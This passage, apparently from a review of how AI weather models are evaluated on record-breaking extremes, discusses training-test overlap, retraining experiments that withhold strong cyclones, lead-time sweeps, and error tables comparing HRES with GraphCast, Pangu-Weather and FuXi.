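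Again, the model lost to HRES despite the advantage, so the ranking stands. But the result weakens Zhang and colleagues' preferred explanation. They found that the operational version, like the others, underpredicted records by more as the margin grew, and they attributed this to a failure to extrapolate. A model that had trained on those events did not need to extrapolate to them. Something else must explain at least part of its errors, and the smoothing caused by squared-error training is an obvious candidate. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a short period of fine-tuning may teach the model little about any single event.

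For the 2022 ensembles, Van Velthoven and colleagues end their baseline in 2021, at or after the training cutoff of all four models they test. None of the models can therefore have been trained on an ERA5 value higher than the listed record for the same cell, month and hours. For their 2020 retest, they extend the baseline to 2019 to match GraphCast.

A shared baseline still doesn't make the test equally hard for every model. Suppose a cell's highest July temperature was 39 °C through 2018, rose to 40.5 °C in 2021, and reached 41 °C in 2022. The 2022 record is 0.5 K above the cell's July high in WeatherNext 2's training data but 2 K above its July high in GenCast-mini's. Van Velthoven and colleagues point this out and warn against crediting WeatherNext 2's results to its design alone.

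Wessel and colleagues also test WeatherNext 2 on 2022, but with a baseline that ends in 2017. If their forecasts come from the same version of the model, it had trained on four years that the baseline leaves out. By the same calculation as before, at least about 9% of the cells and months with a record would have had a precedent in the training data. This overlap favours the AI model, which won in this study, so the result is weaker evidence of extrapolation. The overlap is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Van Velthoven and colleagues also found WeatherNext 2 ahead on heat records in ERA5 with the longer baseline.

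The simplest safeguard is to end the baseline no earlier than the latest training cutoff of any model in the test. Where that is impossible, how to interpret the result depends on which side the overlap between training and test years favours. If an AI model loses despite having trained on some of the test years, the loss still counts, but a win may be partly due to memory.

### Choosing a model by its test-year score

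A year can lose its value as a test even if no model trains on it. Suppose a team builds ten equally good versions of a model and compares them on 2020 weather. Luck shifts each version's score with a standard deviation of about 1%. If the ten shifts are independent, the best version will on average look about 1.5% better than it really is. If the team publishes only this version and its 2020 score, it will overstate the version's skill, even though the training data for every version ended in 2017.

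In practice all ten versions are tested on the same weather, so the luck in their scores is partly shared and the effect is smaller. The effect is likely to be larger for records than for overall averages, because a few big events supply most of the record cases. Lam and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their design with 2016–2017 data. The problem is harder to avoid across a whole field. WeatherBench 2 publishes scores for 2020, so any developer can see which designs did well that year and build on them.

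The choice of which models to test can also bias the results. Zhang and colleagues picked leading AI models, which had earned that reputation partly through their average scores on years such as 2018 and 2020. Choosing models this way probably inflates their overall accuracy on those years more than their accuracy on records, which few developers had measured.

### Which years to test

One year of weather contains few large events. In 2020 these included the Siberian heatwave early in the year and the American heatwave in August, and a model could do well or badly on them for reasons that have little to do with how well it predicts records in general.

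Conditions in the tropical Pacific also affect where records fall. During El Niño the surface of the central and eastern Pacific is unusually warm, and during La Niña it is unusually cool. Both change the weather far beyond the Pacific and strongly affect temperature records in the tropics. The Pacific moved from La Niña to El Niño in 2018 and from El Niño to La Niña in 2020. Zhang and colleagues found that the physics-based model did better on records in both years, so its lead is unlikely to depend on one phase of this cycle.

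The years also differed in how far records were broken. An earlier version of the study, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), plots the errors for records broken by up to about 4 K in 2018 and about 6 K in 2020, so the evidence on the largest margins comes mainly from 2020.

The newer studies of AI ensembles rely mainly on 2022, the third La Niña year in a row. Van Velthoven and colleagues found few heat records near the equator that year, partly because the Pacific was cool and partly because the baseline includes the very high tropical temperatures of the 1997–98 and 2015–16 El Niños. A good result for 2022 is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast record heat in the tropics. Adding a strong El Niño year to the held-out years would help more than adding another year like 2022.

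So far, researchers have chosen years largely based on which forecasts were archived. WeatherBench 2 has GraphCast forecasts only for 2018 and 2020 and FuXi forecasts only for 2020, so Zhang and colleagues could compare all their models only for 2020. Both studies of AI ensembles used 2022, partly because forecasts were available for it. Van Velthoven and colleagues still had to drop the first ten days of that year because the WeatherNext 2 archive did not include the December 2021 forecasts they needed for early January.

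Researchers can get around this when developers release the model itself. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini themselves. GraphCast's code and trained parameters are also public. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's AI chips, so two forecasts a day for a year would take about 12 hours. Every year from 2023 on comes after all the training cutoffs in the table.

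The results of Lam and colleagues suggest that a model does somewhat worse as the gap between its training data and the test year grows, so a poor score on records set in 2025 could partly reflect the model's age. Scoring the model on ordinary days from the same year would show how much accuracy it had lost in general.

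## Removing extreme events from the training data and retraining

Retraining can help show whether a model misses records because it lacks precedents for them or because it smooths its forecasts. Researchers remove a class of events from the training data, train a new copy of the model on what is left, and test it on the removed class alongside a copy trained on everything. The cost of the missing events is then

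error of the copy trained without them − error of the copy trained with them

Both copies have the same design and training settings, and they forecast the same test events from the same starting states. They should also smooth their forecasts to a similar extent, so most of that effect cancels out. Suppose the full copy forecasts a storm's central pressure 10 hPa too high on average, and the reduced copy 30 hPa too high. About 20 hPa of the error comes from the missing storms, and the other 10 hPa has some other cause. (The hectopascal, hPa, is the usual unit of air pressure. Sea-level pressure averages about 1,013 hPa, and stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres.)

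Removing extreme events also shrinks the dataset, so a third version of the dataset should lose the same amount of ordinary data instead. Training starts from random parameters, so two networks trained on identical data will differ somewhat, and researchers need to train several networks on each version.

The test events also have to stay the same. In *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?*, Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025) held out one emissions scenario at a time from the training data of climate emulators, which are neural networks that imitate climate models. One network's temperature errors were 28–69% above its baseline when the highest-emissions scenario was held out, and 11–25% below it when the second-highest was held out. This pattern would be expected if the network interpolates well and extrapolates badly, but the baseline errors came from a different,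 more moderate scenario, so the highest-emissions scenario may just have been harder to predict.

### The Lorenz experiment

Messori and colleagues trace this kind of test back to a 2019 experiment on the Lorenz-63 system, a very rough model of atmospheric motion with three variables:

d*x*/d*t* = 10(*y* − *x*)

d*y*/d*t* = *x*(28 − *z*) − *y*

d*z*/d*t* = *xy* − (8/3)*z*

The solution, plotted in three dimensions, traces two wings like a butterfly's and switches between them unpredictably. The same equations hold in both wings, so a network that had learned the equations from one wing should also work in the other.

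Scher and Messori (2019), in *Generalization properties of feed-forward neural networks trained on Lorenz systems*, trained small networks to predict the state of a Lorenz system a short step ahead. Networks trained on both wings of the system's butterfly-shaped attractor typically had errors below 0.03. Those trained on only one wing did about as well in that wing, but their errors in the other were around 0.7, too large for the forecasts to be useful. A longer forecast that started in the missing wing went straight back to the wing used for training.

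The results depended heavily on the distance from the training data. When the researchers removed only the tip of one wing, errors there were about ten times as large as elsewhere, but the forecasts were still reasonable and long runs entered the missing region.

Scher and Messori also took a network trained on both wings and held constant the outputs of the 20 units in each layer that varied least in the left wing. Forecasts for the left wing hardly changed, while errors in part of the right wing rose sharply. The network had apparently learned separate rules for the two wings instead of the equations that govern both. *A neural operator framework for data-driven discovery of stability and receptivity* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which five networks trained on one wing reproduced the system's response to small changes most reliably where the training data were dense.

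The result did not hold for Lorenz-95, a model with 40 variables arranged in a ring. There the networks forecast the removed region as accurately as the rest. However, one of the two removals took out states in which every wave was weak, so that test did not require the networks to predict waves stronger than those in their training data.

### FourCastNet without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the weather model FourCastNet with and without strong tropical cyclones in its training data. The full dataset was ERA5 for 1979–2015, about 54,000 six-hourly states of the atmosphere.

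Forecasters rank these storms from Category 1 to Category 5 by wind speed. ERA5's coarse grid makes the storms appear too weak, so the researchers used pressure thresholds instead. They removed every state with a sea-level pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which roughly corresponds to a storm of Category 3 or above. The last stage of training uses forecasts two steps ahead, so they also removed the two states before each removed state. For the test, they chose storms whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which roughly corresponds to Category 5 in ERA5.

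The table lists the five versions. The last two shares are estimates from the researchers' breakdown of the removed states by ocean basin.

| Version | States removed from training | Share removed | Pressure forecasts for Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | None | 0% | Fairly accurate, somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | Random states without strong cyclones | 25% | About the same as Full |
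| No strong cyclones | All states with a strong cyclone | 25% | Stall near 980 hPa |
| None in western Pacific | States with a strong cyclone there | About 13% | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |
| None in North Atlantic | States with a strong cyclone there | About 2% | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |

The researchers trained each of the five versions five times, making 25 models. The supporting information lists the 20 test storms, from 2018 to 2023. Thirteen were in the western Pacific, four in the North Atlantic and three in the Indian Ocean. One of the Indian Ocean storms existed only in ERA5, because of an error in the underlying physics-based model. Each model forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 5 × 51 × 20 = 5,100 forecasts per version. Because these forecasts cover only 20 storms, they provide less evidence than their number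 suggests.

Ordinary scores did not show a problem. The full, random-removal and no-strong-cyclone versions had similar errors in forecasts from 24 dates in 2018, both globally and in the tropics. All three were also about equally good at predicting the tracks of the Category 5 storms and the pressure of Category 1–2 storms.

Their pressure forecasts for the strongest storms were very different. In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a day. The full and random-removal versions predicted the rapid strengthening about a day late, but nearly all their forecasts had the pressure falling below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the version without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first and then slowly regaining strength, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on that version would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

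The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecasts started a day before the storm crossed 988 hPa, the model trained without strong cyclones had some skill for about a day. The predicted strengthening then slowed sharply near the threshold, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecasts started a day after the crossing, so that the starting state was outside the training range, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. None of its forecasts reached the lowest observed pressures. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

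The full version also forecast cyclones that were too weak, possibly because of smoothing. But smoothing can't explain why the version trained without strong cyclones had a much larger error. The smaller dataset can't explain it either, because the version with data removed at random did about as well as the full one. This is the clearest evidence so far that a weather model can fail on extremes because its training data lack them.

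### Was the problem a lack of physics?

One alternative explanation is that the reduced version lost track of the physics of cyclones. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the wind around a storm approximately satisfies the gradient-wind balance:

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*

The left side is the inward force from the pressure difference, where *Z* is the height of a surface of constant pressure, *r* is the distance from the storm's centre, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The right side combines the centrifugal force on a wind of speed *V* with the effect of the Earth's rotation, *f*.

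Sun and colleagues found that the storms in ERA5 satisfied this balance, but that within about 200 km of the centre the forecast storms did not, whether or not the model had trained on strong cyclones. The full version predicted the storms' strength much better, but its storms were no closer to this balance, within the uncertainty. Forcing a model to satisfy the balance might therefore do little to improve its forecasts of unseen storms.

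### What the removal does to the remaining data

The removal rule may explain part of the failure. Suppose 100 training states contain a storm at 990 hPa. Six hours later, 60 of the storms have dropped to 984 hPa and 40 are at 991 hPa, for an average of about 987 hPa. The rule deletes the 60 states whose storms fell below 988 hPa. The network trains only on the other 40 and learns that a storm at 990 hPa weakens slightly.

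In effect, the network trained on an archive in which no tropical storm ever strengthened past 988 hPa, and its forecasts stalled close to that value. A natural archive has the same bias near its most extreme value, but there the bias affects only a handful of states. Here it affected many more, because storms often crossed the cut-off. The experiment can't show how much of the stall came from this bias and how much from a general inability to extrapolate.

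The model also had to extrapolate a long way, from 988 hPa to below 970 hPa with no tropical examples in between, because Categories 3 and 4 were missing from the training data as well. Most new records exceed the old one by much less. The Lorenz networks performed far better when the training data lacked only a wing tip than when it lacked a whole wing, and FourCastNet might do better if only the Category 5 storms were removed. Repeating the experiment with several thresholds would show how quickly the errors grow with distance from the training data.

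The random-removal version controls well for the amount of training data but not for its balance. It kept every state with a strong cyclone but lost a quarter of all states, so the share with strong cyclones rose from 25% to 33%. This probably made little difference, since the full version performed about as well with the lower share.

### Learning from storms in other regions

The two versions that each lacked strong cyclones from one basin did much better in that basin than the version trained without any. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version without western Pacific examples was about as good as the full one. Sun and colleagues suggest that these two versions did worse than the full one because they were trained on fewer intense storms overall. That makes sense for the western Pacific, which supplied about half of the removed states, but is less convincing for the North Atlantic,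 which supplied only 9%. Some of what the network learns about storms may therefore be tied to their location, though it is hard to be sure with only four North Atlantic test storms.

*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the Dubai flood, defines two ways a model could predict a locally unprecedented event. Extrapolation means learning from weaker events in the same place. Translocation means learning from events in other regions that are at least as strong and have similar dynamics.

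The storm of April 2024 brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to a 100 km × 100 km box around Dubai, according to ERA5. The highest value there in 1979–2021 was 33 mm. The table shows the peaks that two AI models forecast.

| Forecast | Peak 12-hour rainfall |
|---|---|
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | About 41 mm |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | 55 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | About 25 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |

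The wind and humidity were each within their local range, though near its edge, but their combination was unprecedented and carried far more moisture northwards than any earlier storm in the area. However, the training data contained many similar storms between 20°N and 50°N with as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The researchers conclude that GraphCast succeeded through translocation, applying what it had learned from storms in other regions.

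They did not test this by retraining, because training GraphCast without those storms would have cost too much. Instead, they calculated how much its rainfall forecast for Dubai would change if each input value changed slightly. The forecast depended mainly on nearby weather, but also on conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. They take this as support for translocation, but it is rather indirect, because a network can use distant inputs without having learned anything from distant storms. GraphCast also applies the same learned formulas at every point of its internal mesh, so it could apply what it learned in one region to another even if each forecast used only local inputs. The similar storms in the training data and the earlier retraining of FourCastNet are better evidence.

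The researchers looked for extrapolation in five of the heaviest rainstorms of this type from 2020–2023, each with 90–100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30–60 mm. Its global training data included even heavier storms, so these forecasts are weak evidence about extrapolation. They mostly show that the model produces too little heavy rain, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing could have hidden some ability to extrapolate. FuXi's Dubai forecasts also suggest smoothing. One day ahead, FuXi predicted rainfall well above the local record of 33 mm, so the lack of a local precedent can't be the main reason that its forecast five days ahead stayed below the record.

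*Science Advances* published the study in 2026 under a new title, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. According to Messori and colleagues, the published version reports that GraphCast and the European Centre's AI model, AIFS, forecast the Dubai rain up to eight days ahead. The Centre's physics-based model also predicted the rain fairly well, so this event doesn't show a clear difference between the two kinds of model.

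### Withheld floods and Hurricane Harvey

Hydrologists had the same worry about neural networks that predict river flow. *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2022) tested long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process weather data day by day and carry information forward from earlier days. The networks remained relatively accurate on extreme floods compared with a simpler, traditional flood model, even when the training period contained no such floods.

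This seems to be the opposite of the cyclone result, perhaps partly because a river model receives the unusual rainfall as an input, which makes its task easier. FourCastNet had to generate the strengthening of the storm itself. A flood that is extreme for one river may also be ordinary for another, so a network trained on many rivers could benefit from translocation.

LSTMs do have a built-in limit. Each unit in the network outputs a value between −1 and 1, and the usual final step multiplies these values by learned weights *w* and adds a constant *b*. The predicted flow can therefore never exceed

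*b* + |*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|

however much rain falls. Training sets the weights, so a network that has seen only small floods may end up with a ceiling below the largest possible ones.

Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (October 2026) are more optimistic about extrapolation in rainfall itself. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, they present StormGen, which takes the first hours of a storm over southeast Texas and generates many possible continuations. It is meant to give flood planners more scenarios rather than a forecast in the usual sense.

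The researchers withheld from training 96 windows of storm data with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey of 2017. They generated 32 continuations of each, using its opening rainfall and a general instruction to produce an extreme storm. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak. For a 40-hour storm with a peak of 50 mm per hour, this means lasting 32 to 50 hours and peaking at 40 to 62.5 mm per hour. The share did not fall systematically for more severe storms.

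For Hurricane Harvey, the model generated 64 continuations from a single hour of rainfall around the time of landfall. In the median continuation, 268 mm fell in 24 hours on two watersheds north of downtown Houston. The reference value was 168 mm, within the range of the continuations but far below the median.

These results show that StormGen can produce storms beyond its training range, which the FourCastNet version trained without strong cyclones could not do. They don't show how much removing the storms lowered its score, because the researchers did not train a second copy with the 96 windows included, which might have scored 35% or 70%. Tsao and colleagues also report that StormGen tends to make storms too long and too wet, which would help it reach the withheld region whether or not it had learned how extreme storms develop. Some other parts of the paper use placeholder data. The comparison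 with a rival AI model shows constructed examples, and a flood experiment uses altered historical storms in place of StormGen's output.

### Cost and the choice of model

Retraining takes a lot of compute. Each FourCastNet model took about a week to train on four A100 chips, so the 25 models needed about 700 chip-days. Researchers can't avoid retraining by adjusting a finished model, because it has already learned from the events they want to withhold. To limit the compute, Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, which takes much less to train than Pangu-Weather or GraphCast, and studied only one type of extreme.

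They expect newer models to have the same weakness, because these also learn from the archive how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. They cite an evaluation by DeMaria and colleagues, which found FourCastNet about as good at forecasting cyclones as newer models. But their own experiment shows that models with similar skill on familiar storms can behave differently on unseen ones.

FourCastNet's design may also be unusually poor at extrapolating. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) tested several AI models against a physics-based reference model on a 2017 California storm, with the starting conditions changed to those of a warmer climate. The design used in FourCastNet lost almost all of the warming's effect on the storm within 24 hours. SFNO, a later design from the same family, did even worse.

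A small AI ensemble would be a good candidate for the next experiment because it would take less computing power to retrain than a full-size model, and its individual forecasts would not be smoothed averages. Sun and colleagues have published the parameters of all 25 models and the dates they removed from the training data, so other researchers can test the same models on new storms without retraining them.

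## Measuring errors across lead times

Retraining a model takes a lot of compute, but anyone with an archive of its forecasts can check how its errors grow with lead time. A lead-time sweep scores forecasts of the same moments at many lead times, from a few hours to ten days. Every model misses some record-breaking events ten days ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors in the starting state grow until they ruin the forecast. Chaos is a much less plausible explanation for a miss one day ahead.

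### Fixing the target times

The tester first lists the target times and then works backwards. For a record at time *t*, the forecast with lead time τ is the one that started at

*t*₀ = *t* − τ

Zhang and colleagues choose forecasts that start at different times but have the same target time. For a target of 12 UTC on 19 July 2022, forecasts that started at 00 UTC on 15, 16, 17, 18 and 19 July have lead times of 108, 84, 60, 36 and 12 hours.

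Fixing the starting dates instead would mix the effect of lead time with the effect of the weather. Suppose a heatwave struck on 3–5 July and a tester scores every forecast started in July. The one-day forecasts would cover the heatwave, but the ten-day forecasts would cover only 11 July to 10 August. The ten-day errors could look smaller just because the hardest days were missing.

Gaps in the archive cause a similar problem. If the ten-day forecast for a target is missing, the tester also has to drop that target from the two-day scores to keep the sample the same at every lead time. Van Velthoven and colleagues kept 710 of the 730 target times in 2022. For 2020 they kept 686 of 732, leaving out the first ten and last 13 days of the year. The missing days always fall in northern winter and southern summer, so the losses aren't random.

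### Starting states that include later observations

At 00 and 12 UTC, ERA5 includes observations from up to nine hours later, while HRES-fc0 includes them from only up to three hours later. The table shows each forecast's actual lead time, measured from the last observation in its starting state to the target time.

| Nominal lead time | AI model started from ERA5 | HRES |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 3 hours | 9 hours |
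| 48 hours | 39 hours | 45 hours |
| 240 hours | 231 hours | 237 hours |

The six-hour difference matters most at short lead times. An AI forecast from 00 UTC has almost nothing left to predict at a nominal lead of six hours, because ERA5 uses the same 12-hour batch of observations for its 00 and 06 UTC states.

Starting the forecasts at 06 and 18 UTC would be fairer, because at those hours both datasets use observations from up to three hours ahead. But the archived HRES forecasts from those hours stop at 3.75 days. Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*, handled this in two ways. In one analysis, they started the AI models at 06 and 18 UTC for all lead times but switched HRES to 00 and 12 UTC starts after 3.75 days. In the others, they filled the gap with HRES forecasts started six hours earlier, which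 kept the target time the same but gave HRES older information. They consider the effect of the unequal look-ahead windows small, particularly at long lead times.

Zhang and colleagues had no such choice, because the public archive holds only AI forecasts that start at 00 and 12 UTC. The mismatch favours the AI models, so it can't explain why HRES did better on record-breaking events.

### Day and night

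Many sweeps increase the lead time in steps of 12 hours. If every forecast starts at 00 UTC, those with lead times of 24, 48 and 72 hours end at 00 UTC, and those with lead times of 12, 36 and 60 hours end at 12 UTC. The sweep then alternates between two sets of targets, one mostly at night and the other mostly during the day.

Wessel and colleagues' curves zigzag because they used only forecasts that started at 00 UTC. It is night over about 64% of the world's land at 00 UTC, and the AI ensembles had a consistently larger advantage over the IFS ensemble at the daytime lead times. When the researchers checked forecasts of record heat against weather stations, WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the IFS ensemble at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. With ERA5 as the reference, the IFS ensemble was better at predicting whether a heat record would occur at 72 hours, but the AI ensembles were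 better at 84 hours. A study that reported only one of these lead times could give the wrong impression.

The cause isn't clear. Wessel and colleagues mention that physics-based models have well-known problems with calm, stable air near the ground at night, but that alone should make the AI advantage larger at night.

Starting forecasts at both 00 and 12 UTC, as Zhang and colleagues and Van Velthoven and colleagues did, removes the zigzag because each lead time then covers both hours. The hours also have to match between models. In *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026) ran 392 forecasts with each AI model, starting four times a day, but had only 196 from the European Centre, which started at 00 and 12 UTC. All the lead times were whole days, so only the AI scores cover 06 and 18 UTC.

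### Models that switch networks partway

Some AI systems use different networks at different lead times. Pangu-Weather takes as many 24-hour steps as it can and covers the remainder with 6-hour steps:

- 48 hours = 24 + 24 (two steps)
- 60 hours = 24 + 24 + 6 + 6 (four steps)
- 72 hours = 24 + 24 + 24 (three steps)

Pangu-Weather's 72-hour forecast takes fewer steps than its 60-hour one and never uses the 6-hour network. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of records the model predicted zigzagged with lead time, and they attribute this to its use of two networks. The patchy errors that Pasche and colleagues saw in its forecasts probably have the same cause. A zigzag suggests a change of network if it appears in only one model's curve, or a change in the time of day if it appears in several.

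FuXi uses one network for days 0–5, another for days 5–10 and a third for days 10–15. Decancq and colleagues found a sharp loss of fine detail in its temperature forecasts between days 10 and 11, where the third network takes over. They think this network had learned to smooth more strongly.

### Reading an error curve

Suppose a model's forecasts always fall 2 K short of record temperatures, and chaos adds an independent error of 0.5 K one day ahead and 5 K ten days ahead. The model's RMSE on records is then

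√(2² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.1 K one day ahead

√(2² + 5²) ≈ 5.4 K ten days ahead

A model without the 2 K fault would have errors of 0.5 K at one day and 5 K at ten days. The fault makes the error four times as large at one day but only 8% larger at ten days. A large error one or two days ahead, when the weather is still predictable, therefore suggests that the model can't represent the event, while a large error at ten days may only reflect chaos.

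In the test by Zhang and colleagues, HRES's lead over the AI models on record-breaking events was greatest at short range and smaller beyond five days. The calculation predicts this pattern if the AI models have a persistent fault. Smoothing is also a less plausible explanation for their errors at short range, at least for temperature, because the possible outcomes have not yet spread far apart.

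But the shape of the curve isn't enough to identify the fault. Any constant error has the same effect, including one caused by a mismatch between a model and its reference data. Chaos also shrinks the gap between any two models as lead time grows, whichever is better. The AI ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested were 18–34% better than the IFS ensemble at forecasting heat records two days ahead, but only 2–10% better ten days ahead.

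An error curve for ordinary weather helps to show how much of the error is due to the event itself. Pasche and colleagues compared errors on the three hottest days of the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, when the temperature reached 49.6 °C, 4.6 K above Canada's previous record, with those in the same region in the summer of 2022, which had no extreme heatwave. More than a week ahead, the AI models' errors were up to about three times as large as in 2022, and HRES's were up to about twice as large. During the heatwave, HRES also had smaller errors than the AI models at lead times up to 6.5 days, which was not the case in 2022. Pasche and colleagues suggest extrapolation as a possible reason but warn that the sample is small. Three of the five researchers later worked on the April 2026 study, so the two results aren't fully independent.

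They also plotted errors on a chart with the target day along the bottom and the lead time up the side. A vertical stripe of large errors marks a day that was hard to predict from any starting date. Forecasts from the same starting date lie along a diagonal, so a diagonal stripe marks a poor start that caused large errors over several days. The stripes for the heatwave were mostly vertical in all the models, with hints of diagonals for HRES, so the errors came from weather that was hard to predict rather than from a single poor start.

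### How forecasts of records disappear

Counting the record-breaking values in a model's forecasts shows whether it still predicts extremes at long lead times, which an error curve doesn't show. The table gives Van Velthoven and colleagues' counts for 2020 at lead times of 48, 120 and 240 hours. Each count comes from the same 4.65 million combinations of land cell and time.

| Records forecast | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
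|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, 48 hours ahead | 5,489 | 3,888 | 4,728 | 4,616 |
| Heat, 120 hours ahead | 5,219 | 2,604 | 3,732 | 4,143 |
| Heat, 240 hours ahead | 4,874 | 1,966 | 4,100 | 1,158 |
| Cold, 48 hours ahead | 1,066 | 562 | 561 | 694 |
| Cold, 120 hours ahead | 1,189 | 625 | 556 | 705 |
| Cold, 240 hours ahead | 914 | 1,159 | 460 | 19 |
| Wind, 48 hours ahead | 4,438 | 1,210 | 1,344 | 1,096 |
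| Wind, 120 hours ahead | 4,533 | 810 | 1,369 | 795 |
| Wind, 240 hours ahead | 4,681 | 681 | 1,452 | 38 |

For comparison, ERA5 has 7,754 heat records, 1,084 cold records and 2,676 wind records in the same cases. HRES-fc0 has 4,102, 1,214 and 5,096.

HRES predicts roughly as many records ten days ahead as two days ahead because it doesn't smooth its forecasts towards the average, though it may still put the extremes in the wrong place.

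FuXi's forecasts contain about 700 cold records at both 48 and 120 hours but only 19 at 240 hours, when they also contain almost no wind records. Forecasting so few records may be consistent with minimising average error, which FuXi was trained to do, but it gives almost no warning of a record. FuXi also lost more of its cold records than its heat records, perhaps because, as Zhang and colleagues found, its temperatures are too high on average beyond seven days.

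The three lead times can't show whether the collapse was gradual. FuXi switches to a different network after day 5, so the records may have disappeared suddenly at that point. Counts for days 6 to 9 would show whether they did.

Pangu-Weather's counts change much less, probably because its developers trained it only on single steps of up to 24 hours, which did little to encourage more smoothing at longer lead times. GraphCast forecasts half as many heat records at 240 hours as at 48 but twice as many cold ones. Smoothing should reduce both, so the model may be drifting towards lower temperatures. Zhang and colleagues did find that its temperatures were slightly too low on average.

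Testers also need to measure recall, the share of actual extremes that a model predicted, because a model can predict a realistic number of extremes without predicting the right ones. Decancq and colleagues measured recall 10 to 15 days ahead for six recent heatwaves and for the rest of the world's land during the same periods. They defined extreme heat as a temperature at least two standard deviations above normal, a lower bar than a record. Worldwide, the forecasts of the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction had the highest recall of any model, about 37% at ten days, but they also predicted about 40% more extreme heat than occurred. AIFS, the European Centre's AI model, had the highest recall of the AI models, falling from 17.7% at ten days to 11.2% at 15. The Centre's physics-based model had higher recall than any of the AI models, even though it predicted 15–20% too little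 extreme heat.

FuXi and ArchesWeather, a single-forecast relative of ArchesWeatherGen, had the lowest temperature errors at this range. They were the only models that did better on average than a forecast of the normal temperature for the place, date and hour. Yet at most of these lead times they predicted less than 10% of the extreme heat.

### London, 19 July 2022

The United Kingdom first reached 40 °C during a heatwave in July 2022. Wessel and colleagues examined forecasts of the temperature in London at 12 UTC on 19 July, made from 108 to 12 hours ahead. The temperature broke the 1979–2017 record for that hour and month. Their "observed" temperature is the HRES-fc0 value for the grid cell, not a thermometer reading.

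At a lead time of 108 hours, the IFS ensemble and the AI ensembles gave similar forecasts. As the day approached, the IFS members converged on a temperature that was too low. All 50 were below the observed value at 84, 36 and 12 hours. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

The miss at 12 hours is the most informative because chaos has little time to act in half a day, so the ensemble members should be close to each other and to the right answer. The ensemble's forecasts were too cool, and their spread was too narrow. The reference data can't easily explain this, because HRES-fc0 comes from the European Centre's own model. The ensemble's coarser grid in 2022 may have contributed, and the Centre has since made it finer.

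The physics-based system thus failed at short range, where Zhang and colleagues found HRES strongest. The system could clearly produce record temperatures in general, so a large short-range error doesn't always mean that a model can't go beyond past weather. The error can also come from a bias or an ensemble with too little spread.

For the same hour in nearby Paris, all the ensembles captured the heat, though the AI ones reached the right temperature earlier. In Brussels, the AI ensembles were too hot at first and then became accurate, while the IFS ensemble was too cool at every lead time shown. The miss in London was part of a wider pattern. Across all the heat records of 2022, 39–45% were above every IFS member, depending on the lead time, compared with 9–21% for the two AI ensembles.

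## Measuring errors on the records that occurred

A direct way to test a model on records is to measure its forecast error in every case where a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues built their April 2026 study around this test. Over all cases in 2020, the AI models mostly did better than HRES, most consistently for wind. In the record-breaking cases alone, HRES did best for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time.

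A known weakness of this test is that it selects cases by their outcome, which makes even a perfect forecast of the average look too low. The larger this effect is, the less the result shows about AI models.

### The error on record cases

For each lead time, Zhang and colleagues calculate the RMSE twice, once over every land cell and time and once over only the cases on the list of records. They present the results as curves, but Van Velthoven and colleagues give numbers from their retest of the 2020 forecasts. The table shows the retest errors for forecasts two days ahead, in the same arrangement that Zhang and colleagues use. The records are defined using ERA5, which is also the reference for the AI errors, while the HRES errors are relative to HRES-fc0.

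| Forecast | Temperature, all cases | Heat records | Cold records | Wind, all cases | Wind records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 0.96 K | 0.87 K | 1.25 K | 0.59 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 0.98 K | 1.42 K | 2.00 K | 0.59 m/s | 1.59 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.08 K | 1.48 K | 2.26 K | 0.63 m/s | 1.60 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.02 K | 1.42 K | 1.91 K | 0.57 m/s | 1.50 m/s |

Over all cases the four models are close together. On heat and cold records, the AI models' errors are 50–80% larger than those of HRES, and on wind records about 30–40% larger. (The temperature ranking depends heavily on the reference data, and can reverse when all the models share one dataset.)

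### Bias and the size of the margin

An RMSE does not show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. For that, Zhang and colleagues use the bias, which is the average of forecast minus reference. The two are related by

RMSE² = bias² + variance of the errors

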